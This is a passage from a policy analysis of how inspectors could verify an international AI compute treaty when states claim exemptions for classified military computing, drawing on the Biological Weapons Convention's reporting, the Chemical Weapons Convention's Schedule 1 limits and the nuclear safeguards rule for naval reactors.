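Treaty members agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, to reduce suspicion of one another's biological work. In 1991 they added a declaration on biodefense. The current version, in the United Nations' *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures*, has three steps:

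1. The state answers yes or no to whether it has a biodefense research program, on its own territory or under its control anywhere else.
2. If yes, it describes each program's objectives, main research, organization and funding, and the share of the money that goes to contractors.
3. For each major facility, it gives the address, the laboratory floor area at each safety level, the number of military and civilian staff, the budget, a list of publications and a short description of the work, including the types of germs studied.

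This is a lot of information, and an honest answer could reveal much about a country's defenses. But the biodefense form has no question about how much of any germ a facility holds, even though the treaty's test covers both types and quantities. The third step also applies only to a facility that devotes "a substantial proportion" of its resources to biodefense. The form sets no percentage, so a state could leave out a large contractor that does a little secret work.

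Participation has improved. CBW Events (2025), a service that reports on the treaty's meetings, counts 106 reports in 2023 and 113 in 2024. The BWC Implementation Support Unit had received 108 by September 12, 2025, so more than two-fifths of the members had not yet filed that year. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence building measures*, also find that states restrict access to many of the reports, that few people analyze them, and that there are doubts about whether they are complete and accurate.

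Even if every state filed, the reports would not verify compliance, because no inspector checks them against the laboratories. A country hiding a weapons program can file a report that looks the same as an honest one. The United States filed reports during the years of Clear Vision and Bacchus, but the other members learned about the projects from a newspaper.

### Why the inspection protocol failed

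Members of the treaty recognized this weakness and spent much of the 1990s negotiating a legally binding protocol to supplement it. The draft would have required states to disclose where they did defensive research involving gene-splicing or germs likely to be used in weapons, and to open those sites to international inspection. Battelle's laboratory in West Jefferson, Ohio, where the Pentagon planned to make its anthrax, would probably have been one of them. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and any further negotiation on it.

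Administration officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to keep biodefense projects secret was a significant reason for the rejection. Rosenberg reports that two weeks earlier Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told a congressional subcommittee that several agencies did biological work whose purpose could look ambiguous, and that to protect this work they had refused many of the proposed monitoring measures.

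When asked whether the wish to keep the three projects confidential had influenced the decision, Clarke replied, "Absolutely not." But according to the U.S. Department of Defense transcript, Clarke then listed the danger of revealing American biodefense capabilities among the objections to the protocol. The denial may have been true of these particular projects, but it can't be true of biodefense secrets in general.

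The concern was reasonable, because an enemy who read a report that a vaccine fails against a certain strain would know which strain to use. Many national security officials under both Clinton and Bush thought inspections would reveal the country's weaknesses to adversaries.

Rosenberg blames the protocol's failure on the government's insistence on studying threats in secret. Daley's longer list of causes is more convincing. Companies worried that inspections would expose trade secrets, since a building with a fermenter that inspectors want to see can also contain a valuable process unrelated to weapons. States also disagreed about export controls. Importing countries wanted to be able to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment, while exporting countries wanted to keep the right to refuse. The Bush administration also argued that the protocol would not achieve what its supporters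 promised. The protocol might therefore have failed even if no government had had biodefense secrets to protect.

### Russia's complaint and the talks in 2026

After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia used the treaty's complaint procedures to accuse the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories that had received Pentagon funding. Both governments denied the accusation and said the laboratories monitored disease and protected public health. The treaty's members held a formal consultative meeting in Geneva that September but did not agree on a conclusion.

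Russia then asked the Security Council to set up a commission of inquiry. On November 2, Russia and China voted in favor; the United States, Britain and France voted against; and the other ten members abstained. UN disarmament officials told the Council that they knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine but had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate.

Inspectors might not have satisfied Russia, which was trying to justify a war, but they could have given the other members independent findings instead of a choice between two governments' statements. In August 2026, Russia was still pressing for consideration of its proposal that the yearly reports cover military laboratories abroad.

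In 2022 the treaty's members created a working group to strengthen the treaty, with verification on the agenda for the first time in two decades. By the end of the group's August session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 percent of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But the agreement on each paragraph lapses if the whole report fails. The group works by consensus, and Iran and Russia had both raised objections in recent sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) found that delegates were still deeply divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology, the same kind of dispute that had troubled the protocol.

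On verification, delegates were negotiating over what a future working group should discuss and whether any resulting arrangements could be legally binding, a point on which the United States raised questions. The last scheduled session runs from December 7 to 11, 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. If that session succeeds, its recommendations will go to a review conference in 2027, but inspections would still be years away.

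### Which failures would carry over to compute

Under the BWC, a state that complied could not prove it. The United States was in this position in 2001 if its lawyers were right, as was Ukraine in 2022 if its denials were true. The treaty also failed to expose the Soviet Union, which violated it and denied doing so for years.

Cheating would be easier to expose with compute than with biological weapons, provided that inspectors could measure what chips do at military sites. Daley cites research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that contrasts biotechnology with missile silos, which are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. Daley places large AI clusters between the two, because they need a lot of power, cooling and specialized hardware but can do many kinds of work. In the invented case, inspectors know that 2.4 million chip-hours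 are missing from the accounts. Nobody outside the Soviet Union had a comparable figure for its germ factories. Inspectors would lose this advantage if an AI agreement excluded defense sites from inspection.

Reporting would also work better if it covered chips rather than programs. Under a form like the biodefense one, the government in the invented case might not have to mention its defense ministry's computing, because officials could decide that a sixth of the data center's time was not "a substantial proportion". A register of every large cluster, such as the MIRI draft requires, leaves less to interpretation. An agency could not omit its chips by saying they belonged to another program, and inspectors could check the entries by counting the chips.

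An honest state would have almost the same difficulty clearing itself under an AI agreement. Suppose the defense ministry really did use the missing chip-hours to run existing models. Its government could sincerely assure other countries of this and cite a favorable opinion from its own lawyers, as the United States did in 2001, but those countries would have no more reason to be satisfied than other countries had then. With a limit in FLOP, they would at least avoid an argument like the one over whether a bomblet without a fuse is a weapon. But the ministry would still need a way to show that it had stayed below the limit without revealing what it had computed.

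## Limiting exempt work by quantity and place

Armies that work with nerve agents face much the same problem as the defense ministry in the invented case. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits how much of these agents a state may make, where it may make them and the size of the equipment, and inspectors can check these limits without reading anyone's research. Some of the limits would also work for compute, though the most obvious one, a national allowance, would not.

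### The rules for Schedule 1 chemicals

Schedule 1 is the treaty's list of the most tightly controlled chemicals. It includes nerve agents and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses. Part VI of the treaty's verification annex sets the rules for them, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* has the full text. The treaty's purpose test is narrower for these chemicals, which a state may make or keep only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Part VI also sets fixed limits:

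- A state may never hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and may not acquire more than one tonne in a year. Production, imports and withdrawals from old weapons stocks all count toward the yearly figure.
- With a few exceptions, production must take place at a "single small-scale facility". No reaction vessel there may exceed 100 liters, all vessels above 5 liters may total no more than 500 liters, and the production lines may not be set up to run continuously.
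- One other site may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes.
- Other sites may make up to 10 kilograms a year each for research or medicine. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for these purposes need not declare it.

The 100-gram exemption does not cover protective work. A medical laboratory can make 50 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical without telling anyone abroad, but a defense laboratory that wants a single gram for testing gas masks must get it from a declared site. European AI law, by contrast, exempts defense.

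Unlike the limit on quantity, the limit on vessels restricts how much can be made in one batch. Even if each batch filled every vessel with pure nerve agent, 500 liters would be roughly half a tonne, so a stockpile of 1,000 tonnes would take about 2,000 batches. An inspector can also measure a vessel in minutes, but has to go through records to check a year's production.

The treaty also fixes when a state must report on these sites:

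1. At least 180 days before a new site starts work, the state gives its location and a detailed technical description. Planned changes need the same notice.
2. Before the site opens, the state and the OPCW, which implements the treaty, agree on detailed inspection procedures for it.
3. At least 90 days before each year begins, the state forecasts how much of each chemical the site will make, and for what purpose.
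4. Within 90 days after the year ends, it reports what the site made, used, received and shipped, the largest amount in storage at any time, and the amount left at the end.

Inspectors visit both kinds of defense site and may install instruments there. At the small-scale facility, they must confirm that the state declared its quantities correctly and stayed under one tonne. At the 10-kilogram site, they must also establish that the site made nothing undeclared, that nobody diverted the chemicals, and that the quantities were "consistent with needs for the declared purpose".

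A state doesn't have to publish any of this. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013, since revised in 2022), states can deliver confidential declarations through an official representative or a secure electronic system. It also lists codes for the purposes of Schedule 1 work. One of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons asked the OPCW not to name it, and the organization's reports still call that country "a State Party".

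### The form on protective programs

A second reporting duty in the treaty covers defense work much more loosely. Every member must report each year on its national program for protection against chemical weapons, even if it makes no Schedule 1 chemicals. The treaty took effect in 1997, but its members did not agree on a form for these reports until 2004.

The form in OPCW's *Submission of Information Regarding National Programmes Related to Protective Purposes* (2004) consists mostly of 32 yes-or-no boxes on matters such as whether the government does research on protective clothing or trains soldiers in decontamination. A few items need a written answer, including a summary of the program "in general terms". The form has no question about the quantity of any chemical or the location of any laboratory. One box covers training with "real CW agent or simulants", so a government ticks yes whether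 it uses live nerve agent or a harmless substitute. States have 120 days after the end of the year to file, and the decision preserves their right to protect sensitive information.

Many states do not file it. OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026) names 69 states, out of 193 members, that reported in 2025, and 17 of the 69 said they had no program. This is still an improvement on the 2018 document of the same title, which named only 51 over eighteen months.

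States comply much better with the stricter duty. All 24 states with Schedule 1 sites submitted forecasts of their production for 2026, although three missed the deadline, according to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Six of the same 24 (Iran, Japan, the Netherlands, Serbia, Singapore and South Korea) are missing from the list of states that reported on their protective programs in 2025, so good organization alone probably doesn't explain the difference. These governments seem to take more care over a report on specific sites, which inspectors will check, than over a general questionnaire.

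A compute version of the 2004 form would be easy to write but nearly useless to inspectors, because a defense ministry could truthfully tick a box for "uses AI in intelligence analysis" without accounting for any of its chip-hours.

### How much the inspections catch

At the end of 2024, states had declared 28 Schedule 1 sites, according to OPCW (2025). Inspectors made 11 visits to these sites that year, a rate of about one visit per site every two and a half years. The visits averaged about 21 inspector-days (229 in total), compared with about 8 at an ordinary chemical plant.

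The number was again 11 in 2025, out of 200 inspections across the chemical industry. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year, and it plans 210 for 2026. But the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) warns that it may not complete them because of worsening security, higher travel costs and restrictions in several countries.

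Britain shows that a military laboratory can operate under these visits. Its small-scale facility is at Porton Down, on the site of the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) records an inspection there in 2025 with no unresolved issues. According to its table of past visits, since 2013 inspectors have checked Schedule 1 work in Britain only in odd-numbered years, once in each.

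A predictable inspection schedule is tolerable for chemicals because an arsenal takes a long time to build and is hard to remove. The same schedule would be useless against a banned training run, which a large cluster can finish in a day or two. A compute agreement that borrowed the chemical treaty's limits would need instruments that measure continuously, with inspectors visiting mainly to check them.

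The system also depends on states declaring their sites. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and the OPCW now thinks more than 100 locations may have played a part in the former government's weapons program. Its staff have found 26 problems in Syria's declarations since 2014, and 19 remain open. Inspectors can't enforce a limit on vessels at a site they don't know about, and the same would be true of a limit on chips.

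### Five limits translated into compute

No AI agreement contains rules like these, but a negotiator could translate them roughly as follows:

| Schedule 1 rule | Possible rule for classified compute | Effect in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| One tonne per state | A yearly national allowance in FLOP | Limits how much compute the government can attribute to secret work |
| One small-scale facility and one protective site | One or two named sites for all classified AI work | Rules out the claim at an ordinary data center |
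| Small vessels, no continuous production | A limit on how many chips fast links may join | Makes a large training run slow |
| 180 days' notice of a new site | The same notice for a new classified cluster, with inspection procedures settled before it opens | Fixes the terms of access before anyone is under suspicion |
| Yearly forecast and report of quantities | Yearly forecast and total of chip-hours, with no description of the work | Turns the 2.4 million hours into declared hours of unknown content |

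The rule on named sites would reduce disputes the most. In the hypothetical case, the ministry shares a data center with commercial customers, so its work could explain almost any gap in the accounts. If classified AI work were lawful only in one named building, the government could not cite it to explain missing hours anywhere else. Inspectors could then demand full access to the country's other data centers and use their special methods only in that building.

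Armed forces would have reasonable objections to a single site, which is an easy target for missiles and saboteurs. Intelligence agencies may not want to share a building with the army. Ships and aircraft also need computers on board, although many of those would fall below the 16-chip limit in the MIRI draft. Allowing two or three sites would meet some of these objections and still leave inspectors with a short list of exempt sites.

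A yearly total would be more useful if two parties reported it separately. Under the chemical treaty, when Schedule 1 chemicals cross a border, the sending and receiving states must both report the shipment. For 2023, OPCW found that both states had declared 28 of 29 such shipments, but that 567 of 807 larger shipments of less dangerous chemicals had discrepancies. A data center's operator could likewise report the hours it supplied to the ministry, while the ministry reported the hours it used. If the figures agreed, inspectors would know how much classified work there was, but not whether it included a banned training run.

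### Why a national allowance does not work

The allowance seems to be the compute equivalent of the one-tonne limit. The ministry could compute whatever it liked, and inspectors would only have to confirm that it stayed within the allowance. Whether this works depends on how small the allowance would have to be.

Assume, as in the earlier examples, that one H100 performs 9.9 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The time needed for a training run is then:

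time = size of the run ÷ (number of chips × 9.9 × 10^14)

For a run of 10^24 FLOP, where the MIRI draft's ban begins, this gives:

| H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years |
| 32 | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours |

An allowance that rules out a banned run must therefore be no larger than 10^24 FLOP a year. One chip performs about 3.1 × 10^22 operations a year, so the allowance would keep about 32 chips busy. That might be enough for a small research team, but not for an intelligence agency that translates intercepted messages around the clock, even if the agency never trains anything.

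The ministry in the invented case used 2.4 million chip-hours in a month, the output of about 3,300 chips. Over a year, that comes to about 10^26 FLOP. An allowance large enough for this work would also cover 100 training runs at the threshold of the ban.

The one-tonne limit works because permitted work with nerve agents needs far less material than a war does. The eight states that declared chemical weapons had about 70,500 tonnes of the most dangerous category, whereas the limit would have allowed them eight tonnes in total. In the 26 years it took to destroy those stocks, states withdrew less than three tonnes for permitted purposes, according to the OPCW. With compute, by contrast, the permitted activity of running existing models for many users can easily take a hundred times as much as the banned activity.

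Counting only training toward the allowance would require inspectors to tell training from inference at a classified site, and if they could do that, there would be little need for the allowance. Capping the number of chips at the site doesn't help much either, because 1,000 chips could still complete a banned run in only 12 days.

The limit therefore has to apply to either single training runs or equipment. A limit on single runs matches the danger better, since ten small models are not equivalent to one large model. It needs a rule about further training of existing models, like the one in the MIRI draft, or a state could build up a large run in stages. But to enforce a limit on runs, inspectors must know where one run ends and the next begins, which requires some view of the work itself. Equipment is easier to inspect at secret sites.

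### Slow links between chips

The best candidate for an AI counterpart to the small vessel is a limit on the links between chips. Training a large model quickly takes thousands of chips that work almost as one machine. In the usual method, each group of chips processes its own share of the data, and then all the groups combine their adjustments to the model before starting the next step. Inference can require much less communication between groups, because each group can hold its own copy of the model and answer questions without exchanging data with the others.

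Exchanging training adjustments takes far more traffic than sending answers. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full set of adjustments is 200 gigabytes. A link that carries 400 gigabits per second moves this in 4 seconds. At 1 gigabit per second it takes 27 minutes, and 10,000 such exchanges would take about six months. An answer of a thousand words is about 6 kilobytes, which either link can transmit in under a millisecond.

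Suppose an agreement let the ministry keep its 3,300 chips at a named site, but only in groups of 16, with fast links allowed within each group and only slow links between groups. With fast links throughout, the site could reach the threshold of 10^24 FLOP in three and a half days. A group of 16 working alone would need two years, but all 3,300 chips could still run existing models. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, with little room to spare. For larger models, negotiators might have to allow groups of 64, each of which could reach the threshold in six months.

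Such a limit would suit secret sites because cables and network switches are visible. Inspectors could count them, seal them and measure how much data passes through them without learning what the data contains. Inspectors under Part VI similarly check the size of vessels on their first visit. But replacing a network switch is easier than rebuilding a production line, so the seals and meters would have to stay in place between visits. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to chips until engineers develop reliable controls inside the chips.

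It is uncertain how long slow links would remain an obstacle, because companies want to train models across several data centers and researchers have been working on ways to do it. In 2023 Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a method called DiLoCo. They used it to train a language model on eight groups of chips that exchanged 500 times less data than usual, and the model performed as well as one trained the usual way. Their models were small, with at most 400 million parameters. A year later the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers spread over three continents. By the standard estimate, this took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is within the range that the MIRI draft would require states to report in advance.

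If a 500-fold saving carried over to the 100-billion-parameter model, the six-month wait would shrink to about nine hours, and a link of 1 gigabit per second would offer no protection. Negotiators could permit only much slower links. Even 2 megabits per second would let each group send out about 40 answers of a thousand words each every second, which is probably more than 16 chips can write. Defense agencies also have many satellite images and recorded radio signals, which take up far more data than text. Since most of that data would be input, the agreement could allow a fast one-way connection into each group and a slow one out.

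Reinforcement learning is another complication. A model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, which is inference and tolerates slow links. As developers rely more on reinforcement learning to improve their models, a network too slow for traditional training will restrict less of the work that improves them.

A limit on link speeds would still be useful because it would make large runs slower and less efficient, and would give inspectors something to measure at a site where they can see little else. But compliance alone would not show that no banned run took place, and an agreement that relied on the limit would need to review the permitted speeds every year or so.

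### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

A tonne of nerve agent is no deadlier today than it was in 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, and the treaty's one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals has stayed the same. Its members first amended the lists of chemicals in 2019, adding three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1.

A limit in FLOP ages much faster. If the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, then a model that takes a banned run when the agreement is signed will soon take much less:

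| Years after signing | FLOP needed for the same ability | Time for 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |

Shortly after the fourth year, the figure drops below 10^22 FLOP, and anyone could train the model without permission. The decline may not be smooth. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven on its own. The parties to an agreement might have little warning of another such improvement.

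The obvious remedy is to lower the limits on a schedule, and Scher and colleagues expect that states could change them after an agreement takes effect. For training runs, this could work for a few years, until the limits began to cover university research. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

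Limits on equipment cannot be lowered as far. Groups of 16 chips would have to shrink to about five after one year and two after the next. Two H100s cannot hold a very large model, so the ministry would lose the permitted use that the limit was supposed to protect. Better algorithms would reduce this loss somewhat, because they also make smaller models more useful.

Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research on AI algorithms. They call this unfortunate but necessary, because better software would keep improving AI abilities even if compute were limited. For the medium-sized training runs their agreement allows, inspectors would check that developers use only approved, existing methods.

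That check is hardest at a classified site. If inspectors there measure only quantities, they have to assume the ministry's algorithms are about as good as everyone else's. A ministry whose researchers had secretly found a method ten times as efficient could stay under every limit, report its chip-hours accurately, and still train a model the limits were meant to prevent.

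## Announcing secret but permitted military use in advance: the naval reactor precedent

In the invented case, the government mentions its defense ministry only after inspectors have asked about the missing chip-hours. Nuclear law, by contrast, requires advance notice of secret military work. A country without nuclear weapons may use uranium to power a submarine and keep the reactor's design secret, but it must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, before the uranium leaves the normal inspection system. The chemical treaty also requires advance notice, but inspectors can then visit the sites a country has announced.

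No country has yet completed an arrangement under the nuclear rule. Australia, Brazil and South Korea are discussing one, so the precedent consists of a legal text from the early 1970s and several years of talks.

### Why submarine fuel has its own rule

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, bans all its members except five recognized nuclear powers from making nuclear explosives. Members covered by the ban must accept IAEA safeguards, a system of accounts, measurements and inspections that covers all their peaceful nuclear work. The treaty does not ban submarine reactors, which are military but are not explosives. VCDNP (2023), a research center in Vienna, describes how an IAEA committee dealt with this when it negotiated the model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153. The committee worked from a note by the agency's director general, and the note's language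 on military uses that the treaty left lawful became paragraph 14 of the agreement.

Safeguards resemble the compute accounting described earlier. For each area that it monitors, the IAEA calculates:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Without a special rule, uranium put into a submarine would look like a loss or a shipment to a place inspectors cannot check. Paragraph 14 gives it a separate entry.

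### What paragraph 14 requires

The text of the IAEA model sets out this procedure:

1. The state informs the agency of the military activity.
2. It makes clear that the activity does not break an earlier promise to use this material only for peaceful purposes. A country that sold the uranium may have insisted on such a promise.
3. It also makes clear that nobody will use the material for nuclear explosives while safeguards are suspended.
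4. The state and the agency agree on an arrangement, which specifies "to the extent possible" the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
5. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of all such material in the country, and of any exports.
6. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

The IAEA has to agree to each arrangement, but only to matters such as timing, procedures and reporting. Its agreement "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The IAEA therefore can't reject an arrangement because it objects to the submarine, and it can't ask how the reactor works. The state can't exempt itself on its own, though, because it needs the IAEA's consent to the procedures.

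The state gives up some secrecy in return. A navy might prefer not to reveal how much uranium it has or how enriched it is (the share that is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction), but paragraph 14 requires the state to report both. The rule is much weaker on duration. "To the extent possible" could cover a submarine's whole working life, and paragraph 14 does not itself provide a way to check the promise about explosives during that time.

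### Australia's sealed reactors

Australia plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines through AUKUS, its 2021 partnership with Britain and the United States. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, puts the planned fleet at eight. American submarines would arrive first, from the early 2030s, and the first Australian-built submarine would follow in the early 2040s.

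The fuel is weapon-grade uranium, but it would arrive inside a complete, welded power unit and last as long as the submarine. Australia has also promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel. Getting material for a bomb would be hard to hide, because Australia would have to take a submarine out of service, cut open the reactor, and build a reprocessing plant to extract uranium from the intensely radioactive fuel.

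The IAEA director general's 2024 report on Australia, *Naval nuclear propulsion*, describes the talks between Australia and the agency. Australia must notify the agency by the day it takes responsibility for the fuel, and must identify the material and its expected quantity and composition. The negotiators are also working out what the agency can verify before the fuel enters the arrangement, how long the arrangement lasts, and when safeguards resume. Meanwhile, inspectors have checked design information at the planned shipyard, visited a naval base and collected environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work.

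The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna explained in 2025 that the AUKUS partners' agreement, in force since January of that year, allows Britain and the United States to transfer nuclear material and equipment only once the IAEA arrangement is in place. Australia can't have its submarines without the arrangement, so it has a strong reason to finish the talks. The talks continued in Australia in March 2026, according to a later statement by the Mission, but had not produced an arrangement by September.

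### Brazil and South Korea

Brazil is designing its own submarine and will make the fuel at home from low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for a weapon without further enrichment. Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA also includes Argentina and ABACC, a nuclear inspection agency the two countries run together. Article 13 provides for "special procedures", whereas the standard model agreement allows safeguards not to be applied. The IAEA wants these procedures to support a credible conclusion that nobody has diverted the fuel to weapons.

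Brazil proposed its version of the procedures in May 2022. According to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) report on Brazil, the agency responded with a plan designed to protect sensitive information. Much of the discussion concerns a prototype reactor on land. In September 2024, inspectors checked the reactor's design during construction, using a procedure that the three parties had developed to protect secrets. The agency has also proposed technical measures to protect classified information about the fuel. Rauf writes that the Brazilian talks have reportedly made more initial progress than the Australian ones, although other governments still lack a clear picture of either.

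South Korea joined them in 2026. It held preliminary technical talks with the IAEA in June, and by September it had formally announced that it wanted to negotiate under Article 14 of its safeguards agreement (The Korea Times, *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement*, 2026). In November the agency discussed its first report on the project. A South Korean official quoted in 이's *李 정부 '핵추진잠수함' 청신호* (2026) said the IAEA was "satisfied" with the country's cooperation and that talks would continue in 2027.

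The submarine is many years away, so there is time to settle the procedures, but the three cases suggest that this can be slow. Australia, for example, announced its plans in 2021 and has spent five years on a rule less than a page long.

### Is it a loophole?

Rauf, a longtime critic of the exemption, calls paragraph 14 a loophole. Rauf estimates that the three programs will put several thousand kilograms of uranium, some of it weapon-grade, outside safeguards. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium as enough for one bomb. Inspectors would lose their continuous record of where the material is. Rauf also asks whether a later government could reverse Australia's promises. In InDepthNews in 2025, Rauf warned that the first arrangements would set a precedent for every other country that wants such submarines.

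China has made similar objections to AUKUS at the IAEA's board. The FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) reproduces the speech in which Britain replied for the three partners in September 2026. The partners argue that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval reactors, that paragraph 14 exists to handle them, and that the treaty allows transfers of uranium at any enrichment level for non-weapons purposes if the safeguards rules are met. They also deny that they will bypass the board, since the director general will send it the finished arrangement "for appropriate action", though that phrase does not settle whether the board can refuse.

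The partners are right about the law, I think most readers of paragraph 14 would conclude, but a lawful exemption can still be dangerous.

Their technical answer matters more. In *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, the Australian Permanent Mission says the IAEA will be able to confirm at every stage of the submarines' lives that no declared material has gone missing. Outsiders can't assess this claim until they see the arrangement, which is still being negotiated in confidence.

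Sealed reactors are a good answer to the worry about Australia itself, but less so to the worry about precedent. Another country could cite the same paragraph while making its own weapon-grade fuel and loading it into reactors it could open, and it would then have a much easier route to a bomb than Australia would.

### The American exclusion

The United States has a different kind of exception in its Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement with the IAEA that took effect in 2009. Such protocols give the agency more information and access to more places than basic safeguards do. Article 1 of the US protocol excludes cases where the IAEA would gain access to "activities with direct national security significance to the United States" or to associated locations or information.

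Unlike paragraph 14, the American exclusion keeps secret work out of the accounts. The United States decides for itself what qualifies. It does not have to report a quantity or a period for what it withholds, or return any of it to the system later.

This exclusion does little harm to nuclear safeguards because the United States is one of the five recognized nuclear powers, so the IAEA isn't trying to show that the country has no secret weapons program. The United States also accepted the protocol voluntarily, partly to encourage others to do the same. A similar exclusion would do more harm to an AI agreement, because the United States and China would be the two countries whose compliance mattered most. It would have allowed the government in the invented case to leave the ministry's chips out of its declaration.

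### A notice rule for compute

No AI agreement contains a rule like paragraph 14, but its steps translate fairly easily:

| Paragraph 14 | Possible rule for classified compute | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| The state informs the agency of the activity | Notice 30 days before chips enter classified service | The ministry announces in May that it will use part of the data center in June |
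| It reports the total quantity and composition | Number, type and serial numbers of the chips, and the national total in classified service | 3,300 H100s |
| The arrangement identifies a period | Start and end dates | June 1 to June 30, or at most 2.4 million chip-hours |
| The state promises not to make explosives or break earlier promises | A promise to do no banned or unapproved training, and to respect any conditions set by the country that sold the chips | The government commits itself before anyone suspects it |
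| Safeguards resume on return | The chips go back into the ordinary accounts | Inspectors check them on July 1 |

Inspectors could object to the procedures but not to the mission, and they would not learn what the ministry computed.

The main benefit is that a state could no longer invent a classified use to explain a gap that inspectors had already found. The government in the original case gave no notice, so under this rule its claim would fail even if it were true, and inspectors would not have to guess what the ministry had done. The notice would also limit how much missing computation the classified work could explain. If 3 million chip-hours were missing, or if the missing hours belonged to chips not on the list, the ministry's work could not account for the difference.

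Advance notice would not stop a government that planned a banned run from the start. It could announce military use of 3,300 chips in June, make the required promise and break it. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips would reach the MIRI draft's threshold of 10^24 FLOP in three and a half days, so they could complete eight such runs in a month.

Honest governments would have difficulties too. A submarine takes years to build, and its fuel requirements are known long in advance, but an intelligence agency may need thousands of extra chips on the day a war begins. It could not wait out a thirty-day notice period. Rivals would also learn from a sudden notice that something was about to happen. The agreement could let each state reserve a fixed pool of chips for a whole year, which would hide these surges, but ministries would then have a reason to reserve far more than they normally need.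 Negotiators could discourage this by attaching a drawback to the reserved chips, such as the slow links discussed in the previous section.

### What inspectors can check when the chips come back

After a voyage, the uranium that the reactor has not used up is still there. Suppose a navy takes out fuel containing 500 kilograms of uranium-235 (an invented figure) and the reactor produces 200,000 megawatt-days of heat. A reactor consumes roughly one gram per megawatt-day, so it would use up about 200 kilograms, and about 300 should come back. If inspectors find only 250, the missing 50 kilograms would be enough for two bombs.

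Even this check has problems. The reactor's total heat output shows how hard the navy ran the submarine, which the navy may want to keep secret. If the core lasts for decades, the check may also come too late to prevent diversion. But diverted uranium leaves a shortage that somebody can eventually measure.

Inspectors cannot tell from the condition of returned chips whether they did a banned training run or translated intercepted messages, unless something recorded the work at the time. In either case, the same number of chips comes back, with the same serial numbers and the same capacity for work. The computing time has been used up, and the model that inspectors would need to find does not have to be returned with the chips.

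A trained model can also be in many places at once. Uranium in a reactor can't be in a bomb at the same time, so returning the fuel ends the risk from it, but a state that returns its chips can keep the models it trained on them. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The promise in paragraph 14 covers only the period when safeguards are suspended, so a compute version would have to forbid the state from keeping or using a banned model afterward. Inspectors could not confirm that the state had deleted every copy.

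Inspectors would also struggle to keep the trillion-parameter model from leaving the facility, because an intelligence agency has to take its results out. If the 3,300 chips work in groups of 16 and each group writes four 1,000-word answers per second, they produce about 13 terabytes of text in a month. The model would be less than a tenth of that size, and inspectors could not identify it if the agency encrypts its files.

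A sealed reactor's main protection is physical, since a country can't easily take the fuel out without leaving signs. The check on return would be more useful if it relied on similar protection. Before the ministry's month began, inspectors could confirm that only slow links joined the groups of chips, then seal the cabinets and network equipment. On July 1 they would examine the seals. Intact seals would be evidence that the ministry had not rewired the chips into one fast machine, and checking them would reveal nothing about its work. But the ministry could still have used training methods that tolerate slow links, so inspectors would also need some evidence from the month itself.

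## Testing whether a classified-use claim is plausible

Inspectors can test whether a classified-use claim is plausible before they examine any secret work. They can ask whether the country's armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI on the scale claimed, and whether the site is a likely place for that work. Inspectors will often catch careless false claims this way, though they can miss well-prepared ones.

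### How much AI compute do armed forces use?

The United States is a useful example because it publishes a good deal about its military computing. American figures don't apply to China or to smaller powers, so inspectors would have to build a separate baseline for each country. Building one for China would be harder because it releases far less detail about its defense spending.

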